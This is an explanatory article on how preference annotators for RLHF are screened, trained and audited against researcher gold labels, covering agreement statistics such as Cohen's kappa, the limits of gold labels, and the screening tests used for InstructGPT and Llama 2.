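# Screening, Training and Auditing Preference Annotators Against Researcher Judgments

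## Why preference annotators are checked against researcher judgments

Preference annotators, whom many papers call labelers, are people paid to judge which of two or more outputs of a language model is better. Developers collect thousands, sometimes millions, of these comparisons to train chat assistants, summarizers and other systems. They usually check the annotators' judgments by having the project's own researchers judge some of the same items. They then use the agreement between the two sets of answers to decide which annotators to keep and what to correct in their work. One early reason for this practice was a 2019 OpenAI project in which annotators strongly favored summaries that the researchers thought rather poor.

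### From a comparison to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical score, called the reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the reward is difficult to define because success in many tasks can't easily be written as a formula, and a program that maximizes a flawed formula tends to exploit its loopholes. Developers therefore ask people to judge the results instead. In summarization, for example, the usual automatic measure is ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that ROUGE agreed with their annotators on the better of two summaries about 57% of the time when both came from models trained to imitate human-written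 ones, and about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, when they came from a model trained on human judgments.

Each annotator in that 2020 project compared two summaries of a Reddit post. Before reading the post, the annotator wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which brought out ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. Then, with the post in view, the annotator marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The instructions listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, roughly in order of weight, but gave no rule for trading one against another. Such trade-offs are common. In one post, a woman feared she would break down while trying on wedding dresses. The first summary covered both the dresses and her trouble with the bridal party, but attributed to her doubts she had not expressed. The second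 was accurate but left out most of the story. Four annotators chose the first and three chose the second.

The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. It takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, r. The common assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two of these numbers into a probability:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

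If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers either one is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the outputs that annotators chose tend to get the higher scores. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is a simplification. Because the reward model returns one fixed score per output, it averages over everyone who supplied comparisons, and the average may match no single person's preferences.

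In the last stage, the language model writes outputs for many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to produce outputs that score well. The reward model learned from a narrow range of text and becomes unreliable outside it, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The full reward is r − β log(π/ρ), where r is the reward model's score, π and ρ are the probabilities that the current and original language models give to the output, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators preferred the summaries produced by light optimization against their reward model, but that quality fell with heavier optimization, and the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preferences.

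Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but the annotators' choices still determine what the model is trained toward. In either design, careless clicks do limited harm because errors in opposite directions partly cancel over thousands of comparisons. When many annotators share a habit, its effects don't cancel, so the reward model learns the habit as part of quality and training then pushes the language model toward it.

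### What agreement can show

The simplest check on annotators is the agreement rate: the share of comparisons on which two people, or a person and a standard, choose the same output. Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all two-way comparisons, so a rate of 70% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that dates from 1960, corrects for this. Take an invented case in which an annotator and a researcher judge the same 100 comparisons:

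| | Researcher chose left | Researcher chose right | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator chose left | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Annotator chose right | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 items, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.70. If each had kept the same overall split between left and right but chosen without looking, they would both have said "left" on 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of items and both "right" on 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, which makes the chance agreement p_e 0.50. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that they actually covered:

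κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The invented figures are close to what real projects report. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 comparisons between research reports. They agreed pairwise 71.4% of the time, for a mean kappa of 0.412. Panels can also be very uneven inside. In *PADMÉ* (2026), where three annotators judged 150 pairs, kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.63 depending on whose answers the researchers compared, and all three agreed on 51% of the pairs. (Three coin tossers would manage 25%.)

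The correction matters most when one answer is rare, because chance agreement is then high. Two people who each say "yes" to a random tenth of the items will agree 82% of the time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) has four sets of yes-or-no labels in which fewer than 14% were "yes". Raw agreement exceeded 85%, yet Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, stayed below 0.45. Preference projects can mostly avoid this problem by shuffling which output appears on the left, which keeps chance agreement near 50%. They have to recompute chance agreement when annotators choose among more than two outputs.

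None of these numbers measures whether anyone is right. Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgments of the same item agree, and validity is how far judgments measure the quality the developer wants to measure. Two annotators who always choose the longer summary will agree on every item, with a perfect kappa, but the developer will learn nothing about which summary is better. Poor reliability limits validity, because if one summary is better and two people choose differently, one of them is wrong. But good reliability doesn't guarantee validity. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time on a sample of 300 prompts, while language models doing the same job agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. The models may have judged more carefully, or they may have similar leanings, and their agreement rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

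Comparing annotators with researchers seems to solve the problem because it brings in a standard from outside the group. Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired annotators because they lacked the time to make all the comparisons themselves. Under that definition, annotators' judgments are valid to the extent that they agree with the researchers'. The definition may or may not be a good one, but the 2019 project shows why they wanted such a standard.

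### The summarizer that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human choices. Two of the four tasks were about style, such as continuing a story in a positive and happy way. The other two were summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Annotators working through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, chose the best of four outputs. The researchers supplied written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own, and Scale handled quality control, partly by mixing in benchmark items with known answers.

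Annotators preferred the summaries of a model trained with 60,000 labels to human-written reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and 84% of news articles (CNN/Daily Mail), with three annotators voting on each. Ziegler and colleagues called both results "worrisome" and found that the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source instead of summarizing. It did this 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail. It varied which sentences it copied and usually skipped openings such as "hi" or "hello". But annotators slightly preferred an even cruder method, lead-3, which takes the first three sentences of the text and needs no training. Lead-3 beat the trained model on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

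The paper offers two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers had asked annotators to penalize invented information but had not asked them to penalize copying. They checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries contained no unsupported statements, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate the human references. If this explanation is right, the annotators did roughly what the researchers had asked, and the instructions were incomplete.

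That does not explain why annotators also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues saw a mismatch between the quality they had in mind and the quality annotators were judging. They suggested that annotators who mainly checked for copying could work quickly, because copying is very easy to check. This is a conjecture, since they did not watch annotators at work, but it is plausible for people handling long articles at speed. The habit was also hard to catch because labels arrived during training. By the time Scale had identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that worker's answers. The reward model, trained on at most 60,000 human choices, then scored two million outputs.

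Afterwards the researchers measured agreement on two of the tasks. Five different annotators had answered a small share of the queries, and two authors labeled a sample of 100 of these. The figures are the probability that two people chose the same output as the best of four:

| Who was compared | Sentiment | TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two annotators | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
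| An author and an annotator | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

(The main text of the paper attaches the 38% and 46% to author–annotator pairs. The appendix, which has the full breakdown, is the better guide.)

In the sentiment column, agreement is highest between two authors, lowest between two annotators, and in between for an author and an annotator, as expected if annotators were simply noisier than the authors. On TL;DR, agreement is lowest between an author and an annotator. Annotators agreed more often with each other than with the authors, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the only problem.

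A simple model helps show how much of this oddity random error can explain. Suppose that every item has one best answer, that everybody in a group finds it with the same probability, and that anyone who misses it picks at random among the other three. A mixed pair's agreement above chance is then the geometric mean of the two groups' own agreement above chance. For sentiment this gives √(13 × 37), or about 22 points above chance, so the model predicts 47% agreement, and the measured rate was 44%. For TL;DR it gives √(21 × 36), or about 27 points, so the model predicts 52%, but the measured rate was 38%. Random error therefore explains the sentiment result well but the TL;DR result poorly. A habit shared by the annotators would explain the TL;DR result, because annotators who reward the same feature will agree with one another on the items where the researchers choose differently.

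This evidence is only suggestive. The sample was small, and with margins of 2 and 5 points, the direct gap between 46% and 38% could be partly luck. The model also does not account for authors and annotators finding different items hard. All the sampled outputs came from the language model before its training, so the figures do not show how annotators judged the heavy copying that came later. Agreement rates also cannot identify the habit, because a shared liking for long summaries would produce the same pattern. A taste that the authors shared among themselves would likewise lower their agreement with everyone else.

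Stiennon and colleagues later found that a new group of annotators also preferred lead-3 (an article's first three sentences) to the reference summaries of news articles, and they examined 143 of the judgments to see why. In 20 cases, the annotators had rated lead-3 higher by three points or more. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that was not in it, probably because the references came from "highlights" on the news sites, which were often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the annotators had been reasonable, so a preference for copied news sentences is weak evidence of bad judgment.

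The annotators' preference for copied text is harder to excuse on Reddit posts than on news. In 2019 they chose lead-3, which copies the first three sentences, over the posters' own summaries 97% of the time, whereas simple copying methods did poorly on the Reddit dataset TL;DR in the 2020 project. The two projects are hard to compare directly because the second filtered the posts and restricted the length of the reference summaries. It also trained its annotators to agree with the researchers, so the reversal may show that annotators' standards can change without showing that the new standard is better. Chaudhari and colleagues read the 2020 paper as attributing the copying in 2019 to low-quality feedback, which fits the Reddit results better than the news results.

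Later projects responded with some combination of four steps. Researchers answer a set of comparisons themselves, and their answers, called researcher gold labels, become the standard. Applicants then take a screening test, and the developer keeps those whose answers are close enough to the standard. The developer trains annotators after screening or, in some projects, before it. The 2020 team, for example, showed new annotators which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Finally, the developer audits annotators by continuing to compare their answers with the standard during live work, because those who agreed with the researchers at first may not keep doing so.

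## How reliable researcher gold labels are

Developers who score annotators against researcher gold labels treat the researchers' answers as correct. But when an annotator disagrees with a gold label, either the annotator or the researcher may have misread the text, or the two outputs may be so close that another researcher would have chosen the other one. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, two researchers judging the same pair of summaries disagreed more than a quarter of the time.

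### How researchers settle on an answer

Using one researcher's choice as the gold label takes the least work. To get a more reliable label, three or five researchers can judge the item separately and take the majority choice, or they can discuss the items they disagree on until they agree. A statistical model can also replace the majority vote. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a 1979 method that estimates the true labels and each judge's reliability together, and a later method, GLAD, that also accounts for each item's difficulty.

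Stiennon and colleagues used both separate judgments and discussion. They first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few annotators to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. Later they occasionally judged comparisons again to measure their agreement with each annotator. The earlier discussions of what makes a good summary probably made their answers more alike.

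They also left out every comparison on which either person was indifferent. The treatment of ties can greatly change an agreement rate. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas from an AI system with ideas from other systems. Two people gave the same answer 44.0% of the time and chose opposite sides 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one of them called a tie. If the project had dropped all ties, its agreement rate could have been as high as 81% (44 out of 54). The OpenAI rates therefore probably overstate how often researchers would agree if they had to choose a side every time.

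### How often the OpenAI researchers agreed

The main measurement covers pairs of summaries that both came from a small model trained to imitate human-written ones, because the researchers had judged more of these than of any other kind. Agreement on other pairs depended heavily on how different the two summaries were:

| Comparisons | Two researchers | An annotator and a researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
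| Two summaries from the imitation-trained model | 73% ± 4 | 77% ± 2 |
| Hardest: two highly random samples from one model trained by reinforcement learning | about 65% | about 65% (least proficient annotators) |
| Easiest: a highly random sample from an imitation-trained model against the human-written summary | about 80% | about 85% (most proficient annotators) |
| Comparisons that the researchers had discussed | about 95% | not given |

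Annotators agreed with researchers 4 points more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The margins on the two rates, 2 and 4 points, are one standard error each. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 points, so chance could easily have produced it.

Stiennon and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to difficult, subjective comparisons. Some of it may also come from individuals changing their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer was written with access to personal information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they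 had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". This shows that two people can disagree often without having different standards, but the sample is small and the participants were ordinary users, so it doesn't show how consistent a researcher would be.

People are more consistent on some other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then re-rated some pairs after a long delay with the order reversed, and their ratings changed little. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), annotators scored sections of 50 research papers twice and ranked the sections much the same way both times. A language model was even more consistent on that task, but the paper warns that a model can repeat the same bias on every run.

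### Why discussion weakens the evidence

Agreement of about 95% after discussion may overstate how often the researchers were right. Discussion can help, for instance when one researcher points to a sentence the other missed. But if a junior researcher always deferred to a senior one, they would agree on every item, and their shared answers would be only as accurate as the senior researcher's first impressions.

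Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, worked out what agreement can establish about accuracy when nobody knows the true answers. They derived two limits:

- Suppose that one person is at least as likely as usual to be right on the items that the other gets right. Then the product of their accuracies can't exceed their agreement rate. Two equally accurate researchers who agree 73% of the time can each be right at most √0.73, or about 85%, of the time.
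- Suppose that, on the items one person gets wrong, the other is right at least as often as wrong. Then their agreement rate is a minimum for the second person's accuracy, which here gives 73%.

If both assumptions hold, and if every comparison has a right answer, the researchers' accuracy before discussion was between 73% and 85%. The assumption behind the minimum would fail if the researchers shared a taste for the wrong kind of summary, because they would then make the same mistakes. It can also fail when one researcher talks the other into a wrong answer during discussion. Their agreement still counts toward the 95%, so that rate can't serve as a minimum for accuracy. A developer could test the agreed answers by asking researchers who didn't join the discussion to judge the same items.

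### The highest score an annotator can expect

Disagreement among researchers also limits how well an annotator can score. Even an annotator who always agreed with the majority of researchers would lose a point whenever the researcher who wrote the gold label was in the minority.

Suppose that a share q of researchers would choose the more popular output for some item. The ideal annotator agrees with a randomly chosen researcher with probability q. Two researchers who judge independently agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², because they can both choose the popular output or both choose the other. Let m be the popular output's lead, meaning its share of the choices minus the other output's share, so that q = (1 + m)/2. The two probabilities become:

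Ideal annotator and a researcher: (1 + m)/2

Two researchers: (1 + m²)/2

Let r be the agreement rate between two researchers over all items. Then the average of m² must be 2r − 1. The ideal annotator's score depends on the average of m itself, which r doesn't fix, but r does limit it. Since m lies between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than m², so its average is at least 2r − 1. And the average of a set of numbers can't exceed the square root of the average of their squares, so the average of m is at most √(2r − 1). Putting these limits into the annotator's formula gives:

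r ≤ ideal annotator's agreement with one researcher ≤ (1 + √(2r − 1))/2

If two researchers agree on 73% of items (r = 0.73), an ideal annotator would match a researcher's label 73% to 84% of the time. The figure is 84% if all items are equally hard, because researchers then split about 84 to 16 on every item and the ideal annotator picks the majority label. It is 73% if researchers are unanimous on 46% of items and split evenly on the other 54%, because the ideal annotator then matches the label on all the unanimous items and half of the rest. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) makes the same general point, that one agreement score can correspond to very different reliabilities depending on which items people dispute.

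Someone can agree with researchers more often than the researchers agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) show this by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. They created two artificial annotators that applied the same rule with random errors, and trained a simple model on labels from both. The annotators' mean kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's mean kappa with them was about 0.35, because the model had learned the rule without copying the errors. The annotators shared one rule, so the result also applies to a single person who judges everything twice, and a consistent judge can agree with that person more often than the person agrees with themselves.

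Real people show a similar pattern. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments, and any two of them agreed 56.0% of the time. The formula puts the ideal judge's agreement with one person between 56% and 67%. The majority side drew 65.2% of the votes on average, which is roughly the score the ideal judge would get, so these items were close to the case where all items are equally hard. A language model matched the majority's choice 72.0% of the time. This can exceed 67% because that limit applies to agreement with a single person, and a majority vote is less noisy.

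### What 77% agreement means

The OpenAI annotators' 77% falls between 73% and 84%. If all the items were equally hard, a score of 77% would mean that annotators took the researchers' majority side about 90% of the time, compared with 84% for a typical researcher, so the annotators would have been more consistent. But 77% is only one standard error above the researchers' measured 73%, so the researchers' true rate could plausibly also be 77%, which would make the two groups equally consistent. If the items were instead a mix of ones on which researchers were unanimous and ones on which they chose at random, even an ideal annotator should have scored 73%, and the extra points would have to be luck. The comparison therefore can't settle whether annotators judged better than researchers. Even a clear lead would only show that annotators followed the researchers' common taste more consistently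 than individual researchers did.

Another result from the project suggests that the real ceiling was nearer 84% than 73%. On training items judged by several annotators, a single annotator agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, and the most common answer of three annotators agreed 77% of the time. If every annotator and researcher had the same chance of choosing the more popular answer on every item, going from one annotator to three would raise agreement from 72% to about 78%. If people chose at random on the disputed items, it would not raise agreement at all. The actual gain of 5 points is close to the roughly 6 points expected in the first case. However, Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for this gain, and it comes from a different set of items than the main comparison.

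Using several researchers for each gold label raises the ceiling in the same way. If three researchers judge separately and each has an 84% chance of choosing the popular output, their majority chooses it with probability 0.84³ + 3 × 0.84² × 0.16, or about 93%, so an ideal annotator would agree with the majority label 93% of the time. Extra votes don't help on coin-toss items, because the majority is still equally likely to choose either output.

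| Gold label, when two researchers agree 73% of the time | Ideal score if disputed items are coin tosses | Ideal score if all items are equally hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One researcher's choice | 73% | 84% |
| Majority of three | 73% | 93% |
| Only items on which all three agree | 89% | 99% |

### Choosing which items to keep

Many projects go further and keep only the items on which the researchers agree unanimously. With three researchers and 73% pairwise agreement, this discards about 40% of the items, whatever the mix of easy and hard ones. A lone dissenter disagrees with both of the others, which makes two of the three pairs disagree, so the share of split items is 1.5 times the 27% disagreement rate. The remaining labels are much more reliable, but some may still be luck, because three people tossing coins all get the same result a quarter of the time. In the coin-toss case, almost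 a quarter of the unanimous items would have no real favorite, so the ideal score is only 89%.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) similarly selected items for clarity. It tested whether language models can identify when to ignore a user's stored preferences, such as a taste for jokes when the task is a letter to a court clerk. Human annotators wrote the gold labels, and the team kept only cases with a clear answer, filtering out those on which judgments might vary between cultures. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also narrowed its data, training and testing its model only on "much better" choices because people so often reversed their "slightly better" ones. This left 291 of the 673 pairs on which people had stated a preference.

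Requiring unanimous labels makes sense when the aim is to catch people who don't read the texts, since anyone paying attention should get the clear cases right. It is a poor way to learn how annotators handle difficult trade-offs. The wedding-dress post described earlier, on which annotators split four to three between an accurate summary and a fuller one, would probably be excluded. Two applicants could both score 95% on clear items and then make opposite choices whenever accuracy conflicts with coverage.

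Selection can also make a test less like the later work. The OpenAI researchers agreed most often when one summary came from an imitation-trained model and the other from a person, and least often when both came from one model trained by reinforcement learning. As training progresses, developers need more judgments on the hard pairs. By the formula above, an ideal annotator would score between 80% and 89% against one researcher on the easiest pairs, but between 65% and 77% on the hardest. An annotator whose judgment hadn't changed could therefore seem to get worse because the project had moved on to closer pairs. Drawing the gold set from every kind of comparison in the live work, and reporting scores separately for each, would help distinguish a change in the annotator from a change in the pairs. It would also keep some of the difficult items, though the scores would be noisier.

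### Errors in finished gold labels

A gold label can also be plainly wrong. The best-known early evidence comes from image, text and audio datasets, where many items have a correct answer that people can check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets. For each flagged item they checked, they asked five crowd workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three supported it. About half of the checked labels were wrong by this standard, which put the average error rate at at least 3.3%. Rates for individual datasets ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches. Some corrections were also wrong, including a few on which all five workers had agreed.

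More recently, Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined four sets of gold-labeled preference comparisons that developers use to test reward models and AI judges, along with three sets of factual questions. They collected answers from 114 models and looked for items on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to reject the official answer. They fitted two curves to each item, one on which the most capable models always match the label and one on which they never do, and flagged the 874 items that the second curve fitted better. Of these, 81% were mislabeled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. These rates imply that roughly one item in 15 was faulty overall.

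GPT-5.4, a language model, reached those verdicts by weighing the judgments of several other models, so the estimate could partly reflect preferences that language models share. But some of the errors are easy to recognize. In one comparison, the answer labeled better stated that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Land and Bikel inspected flagged items by hand and found three common causes. Some labels followed a mechanical rule, such as rewarding an answer for meeting a format requirement when the other answer served the user better. Other labels were errors copied from an older dataset, and some items had no single best answer.

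In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited the test portion of HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic, and used language models to decide which suspicious labels were wrong. Models trained on human preferences disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of those items, and on 87% to 95% of the items where three arbitrator models had all judged the label wrong. This makes simple human error more likely, but the evidence is still only agreement between two groups of language models. The labels also came from ordinary annotators, and researchers' labels may or may not be more accurate.

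Benchmark makers who recheck their own answers also find many mistakes. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of Islamic scholarship, had its expert panel re-examine 462 suspicious items before release. The panel corrected 112, and 78 of those corrections changed or completed the gold answer. *Jais 3* (2026) reports an audit of Arabic benchmarks in which a wrong gold answer was the most common fault, affecting about half of the removed items. It also notes that a new version of Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, revised 28 of the original 89 tasks.

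None of these audits gives an error rate that a preference project could simply adopt, because they mostly checked items that already looked suspicious. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports wrong gold labels in 23.8% of the cybersecurity questions it checked, but doesn't extend that rate to whole benchmarks because those questions had been flagged. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, likewise doesn't estimate its overall error rate and notes that measuring it would take a uniform random audit. A developer could run such an audit on researcher gold labels by having researchers judge a random sample again some weeks later, with the old answers hidden and the order of the outputs shuffled.

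Random errors in gold labels mostly narrow the gaps between annotators' scores. If 6% of the labels are randomly wrong, an annotator who is right on 90% of items will score about 85%. Errors that come from the researchers' habits do more damage, because they raise the scores of annotators who share those habits. If the researchers tend to overlook invented details in fluent summaries, an annotator who also overlooks them will outscore one who catches them.

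Models have also scored well by matching wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image classifiers did better than smaller ones on mislabeled items when scored against the original labels, but worse when scored against labels that people had corrected. Land and Bikel found that one highly ranked reward model agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. They suspect that it had seen the test data in training or had overfitted to that kind of benchmark. An annotator who scores unusually high on gold items that later prove to be wrong may likewise have learned the researchers' mistakes or seen the answers.

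## Screening tests and agreement cutoffs

Screening tests use agreement with researcher gold labels to decide which annotators to hire. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the most detailed public accounts. It describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that learned from human feedback to follow instructions. The researchers hired about 40 annotators through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing site. Earlier OpenAI projects had mostly dealt with summaries, but these annotators would see all kinds of requests, including some on controversial subjects. The researchers therefore designed the test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs.

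### The InstructGPT test

In one part of the test, applicants read prompts and outputs and flagged any that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political text. The researchers had labeled the same items and looked for at least 75% agreement. The difficulty of reaching that cutoff depends on the share of sensitive items, which they don't report. If 20% of the items were sensitive, an applicant who never flagged anything would agree with the researchers 80% of the time and pass, with a kappa of zero. If half were sensitive, the same applicant would score 50%.

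Applicants also ranked several outputs for the same prompt by overall quality, again with a cutoff of 75% agreement. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain how they compared two rankings. They may have split each ranking into pairs, as they did when training the reward model. In live work, annotators ranked four to nine outputs at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. But these pairs aren't independent, because an applicant who misjudges one output can get every pair that includes it wrong. A test of 72 pairs could come from only two prompts, which would provide much less information about an applicant than 72 separate comparisons.

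The same team would write example answers for the model to imitate, so applicants answered a few sensitive prompts that needed careful responses. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of 6.

The last criterion was the applicant's answer to the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" OpenAI couldn't legally choose contractors by demographic group, so the researchers used the answers to assemble a team that collectively covered many areas. There was no pass mark, and the answers measure confidence, which may differ from ability. Of the 19 annotators who later filled in a voluntary survey, more than half identified as Southeast Asian and none as Middle Eastern or Indigenous, so the team may have relied on outsiders' judgment for some groups.

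The researchers treated all the cutoffs as soft and made the final choice subjectively, using anonymized results. If they had applied the two 75% cutoffs strictly, with 50 independent items for each, they would have rejected about a third of the applicants whose true agreement rate was 80% on both tasks. With soft cutoffs, excellent written answers could make up for a score of 74% on the rankings. But another team couldn't repeat a selection based partly on impressions. Ouyang and colleagues also don't give the number of applicants, so outsiders can't work out how selective the process was.

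The test also matches some of the annotators' tasks better than others. Three of its four criteria concern sensitive content, but the instructions for labeling training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. This order was reversed only for the final evaluations. The ranking test was the closest of the four criteria to the comparisons used to train the reward model.

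### The four tests for Llama 2

Meta used a longer process for Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download. According to *Llama 2* (2023), applicants had to pass four tests:

| Subject | What applicants did | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in all | 90% on part I, then an average of 4 on parts II and III |
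| Guidelines | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for writing |
| Quality criteria | 31 questions that involved grading answers and ranking answers to the same prompt | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| Writing | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

Meta's cutoff of more than 26 of 31 questions means at least 87% agreement, well above OpenAI's 75%. The two cutoffs are hard to compare because Meta collected answers from several team members before setting its standard, and its questions may have been easier. The order of the tests probably saved work, since Meta screened out applicants with poor grammar before anyone there had to read their longer answers.

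It isn't clear whether the people who made the roughly 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 had passed any of these four tests. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reads them as tests for people who wrote example answers and finds it unknown whether preference annotators also took them. Some details in the appendix suggest that they did. It covers both kinds of work, describes the tests as selecting people for "different data collection tasks", and includes ranking questions, which would be less useful for people who only wrote answers.

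### What developers have disclosed since 2022

Chalkidis examined public documents on six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He found detailed information about annotators only for early GPT, Claude and Llama projects. Later documents contained much less or none. For example, OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and its successors added nothing about how it chose annotators. Commercial secrecy is one likely reason. Chalkidis also points out that developers have shifted their attention to reasoning and other new abilities, and increasingly replace human comparisons with feedback from AI models.

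Vendors can act as intermediaries between the developer and the annotators. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human preferences, the vendors Scale AI and Translated contracted and managed the annotators. Translated also allows annotators to appeal bad ratings, which lets them challenge a standard they think is wrong.

Academic papers often don't report quality control either. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long machine-written texts. Only 22% reported any procedure to ensure the quality of the judgments, such as screening tests, training or pilot studies, and only 6% reported filtering out bad data, for example with attention checks. The count was generous, because a paper got credit for any information at all. These papers used people to evaluate models and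 not necessarily to train them, so the figures don't measure how often preference projects screen annotators.

Some dataset papers report pass rates. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, required 90% accuracy against the research team's answer key and kept 70 of about 200 candidates, or 35%. More recent figures come from related tasks. In *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of how well models understand social norms, 33% of 350 people passed the screening. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), applicants marked passages in machine-written texts. The researchers scored them by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of their marks that were correct with the share of the correct passages they found. They invited the 50 of 230 applicants who scored above 0.5, and 45 accepted.

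A low pass rate may mean that a test was strict, or that few applicants were suitable. It may also hide many wrong decisions.

### How often a 75% cutoff gets it wrong

An applicant's score depends partly on luck, because some items suit them better than others. Call an applicant's true agreement rate p: the share of an endless supply of similar items on which they would match the gold label. If the test has n independent items and requires at least k matches, the chance of passing is:

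P(pass) = Σ C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, summed from x = k to x = n

C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items out of n. On a test of 50 items, a 75% cutoff requires 38 matches, because 37 is 74%. On a test of 200 items, it requires 150.

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing with 50 items | Chance of passing with 200 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 22% | 7% |
| 75% | 51% | 54% |
| 80% | 81% | 97% |

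With 50 items, more than a fifth of applicants whose true agreement rate is 70% pass, and almost a fifth of those at 80% fail. With 200 items, these error rates fall to 7% and 3%, but applicants very close to the cutoff still have roughly a 50% chance of passing.

Several preference projects used far shorter tests. For *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), four researchers judged answers to 200 prompts, then chose 10 items that all four had agreed on and that were not too easy. Applicants had to agree with the researchers more than 85% of the time. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) also used 10 items, which its team wrote from the annotation guidelines, and required a score above 80%. With 10 items, both cutoffs require at least nine matches. An applicant with a true agreement rate of 90% would fail such a test 26% of the time, while one with a rate of 80% would pass 38% of the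 time.

A ten-item test can be enough to catch people who don't read the texts. If passing requires at least nine correct answers, someone who guesses between two options has about a 1% chance of passing. If the items are clear enough for a careful reader to match 98% of the labels, that reader passes about 98% of the time. The test is much too short to separate good annotators from very good ones.

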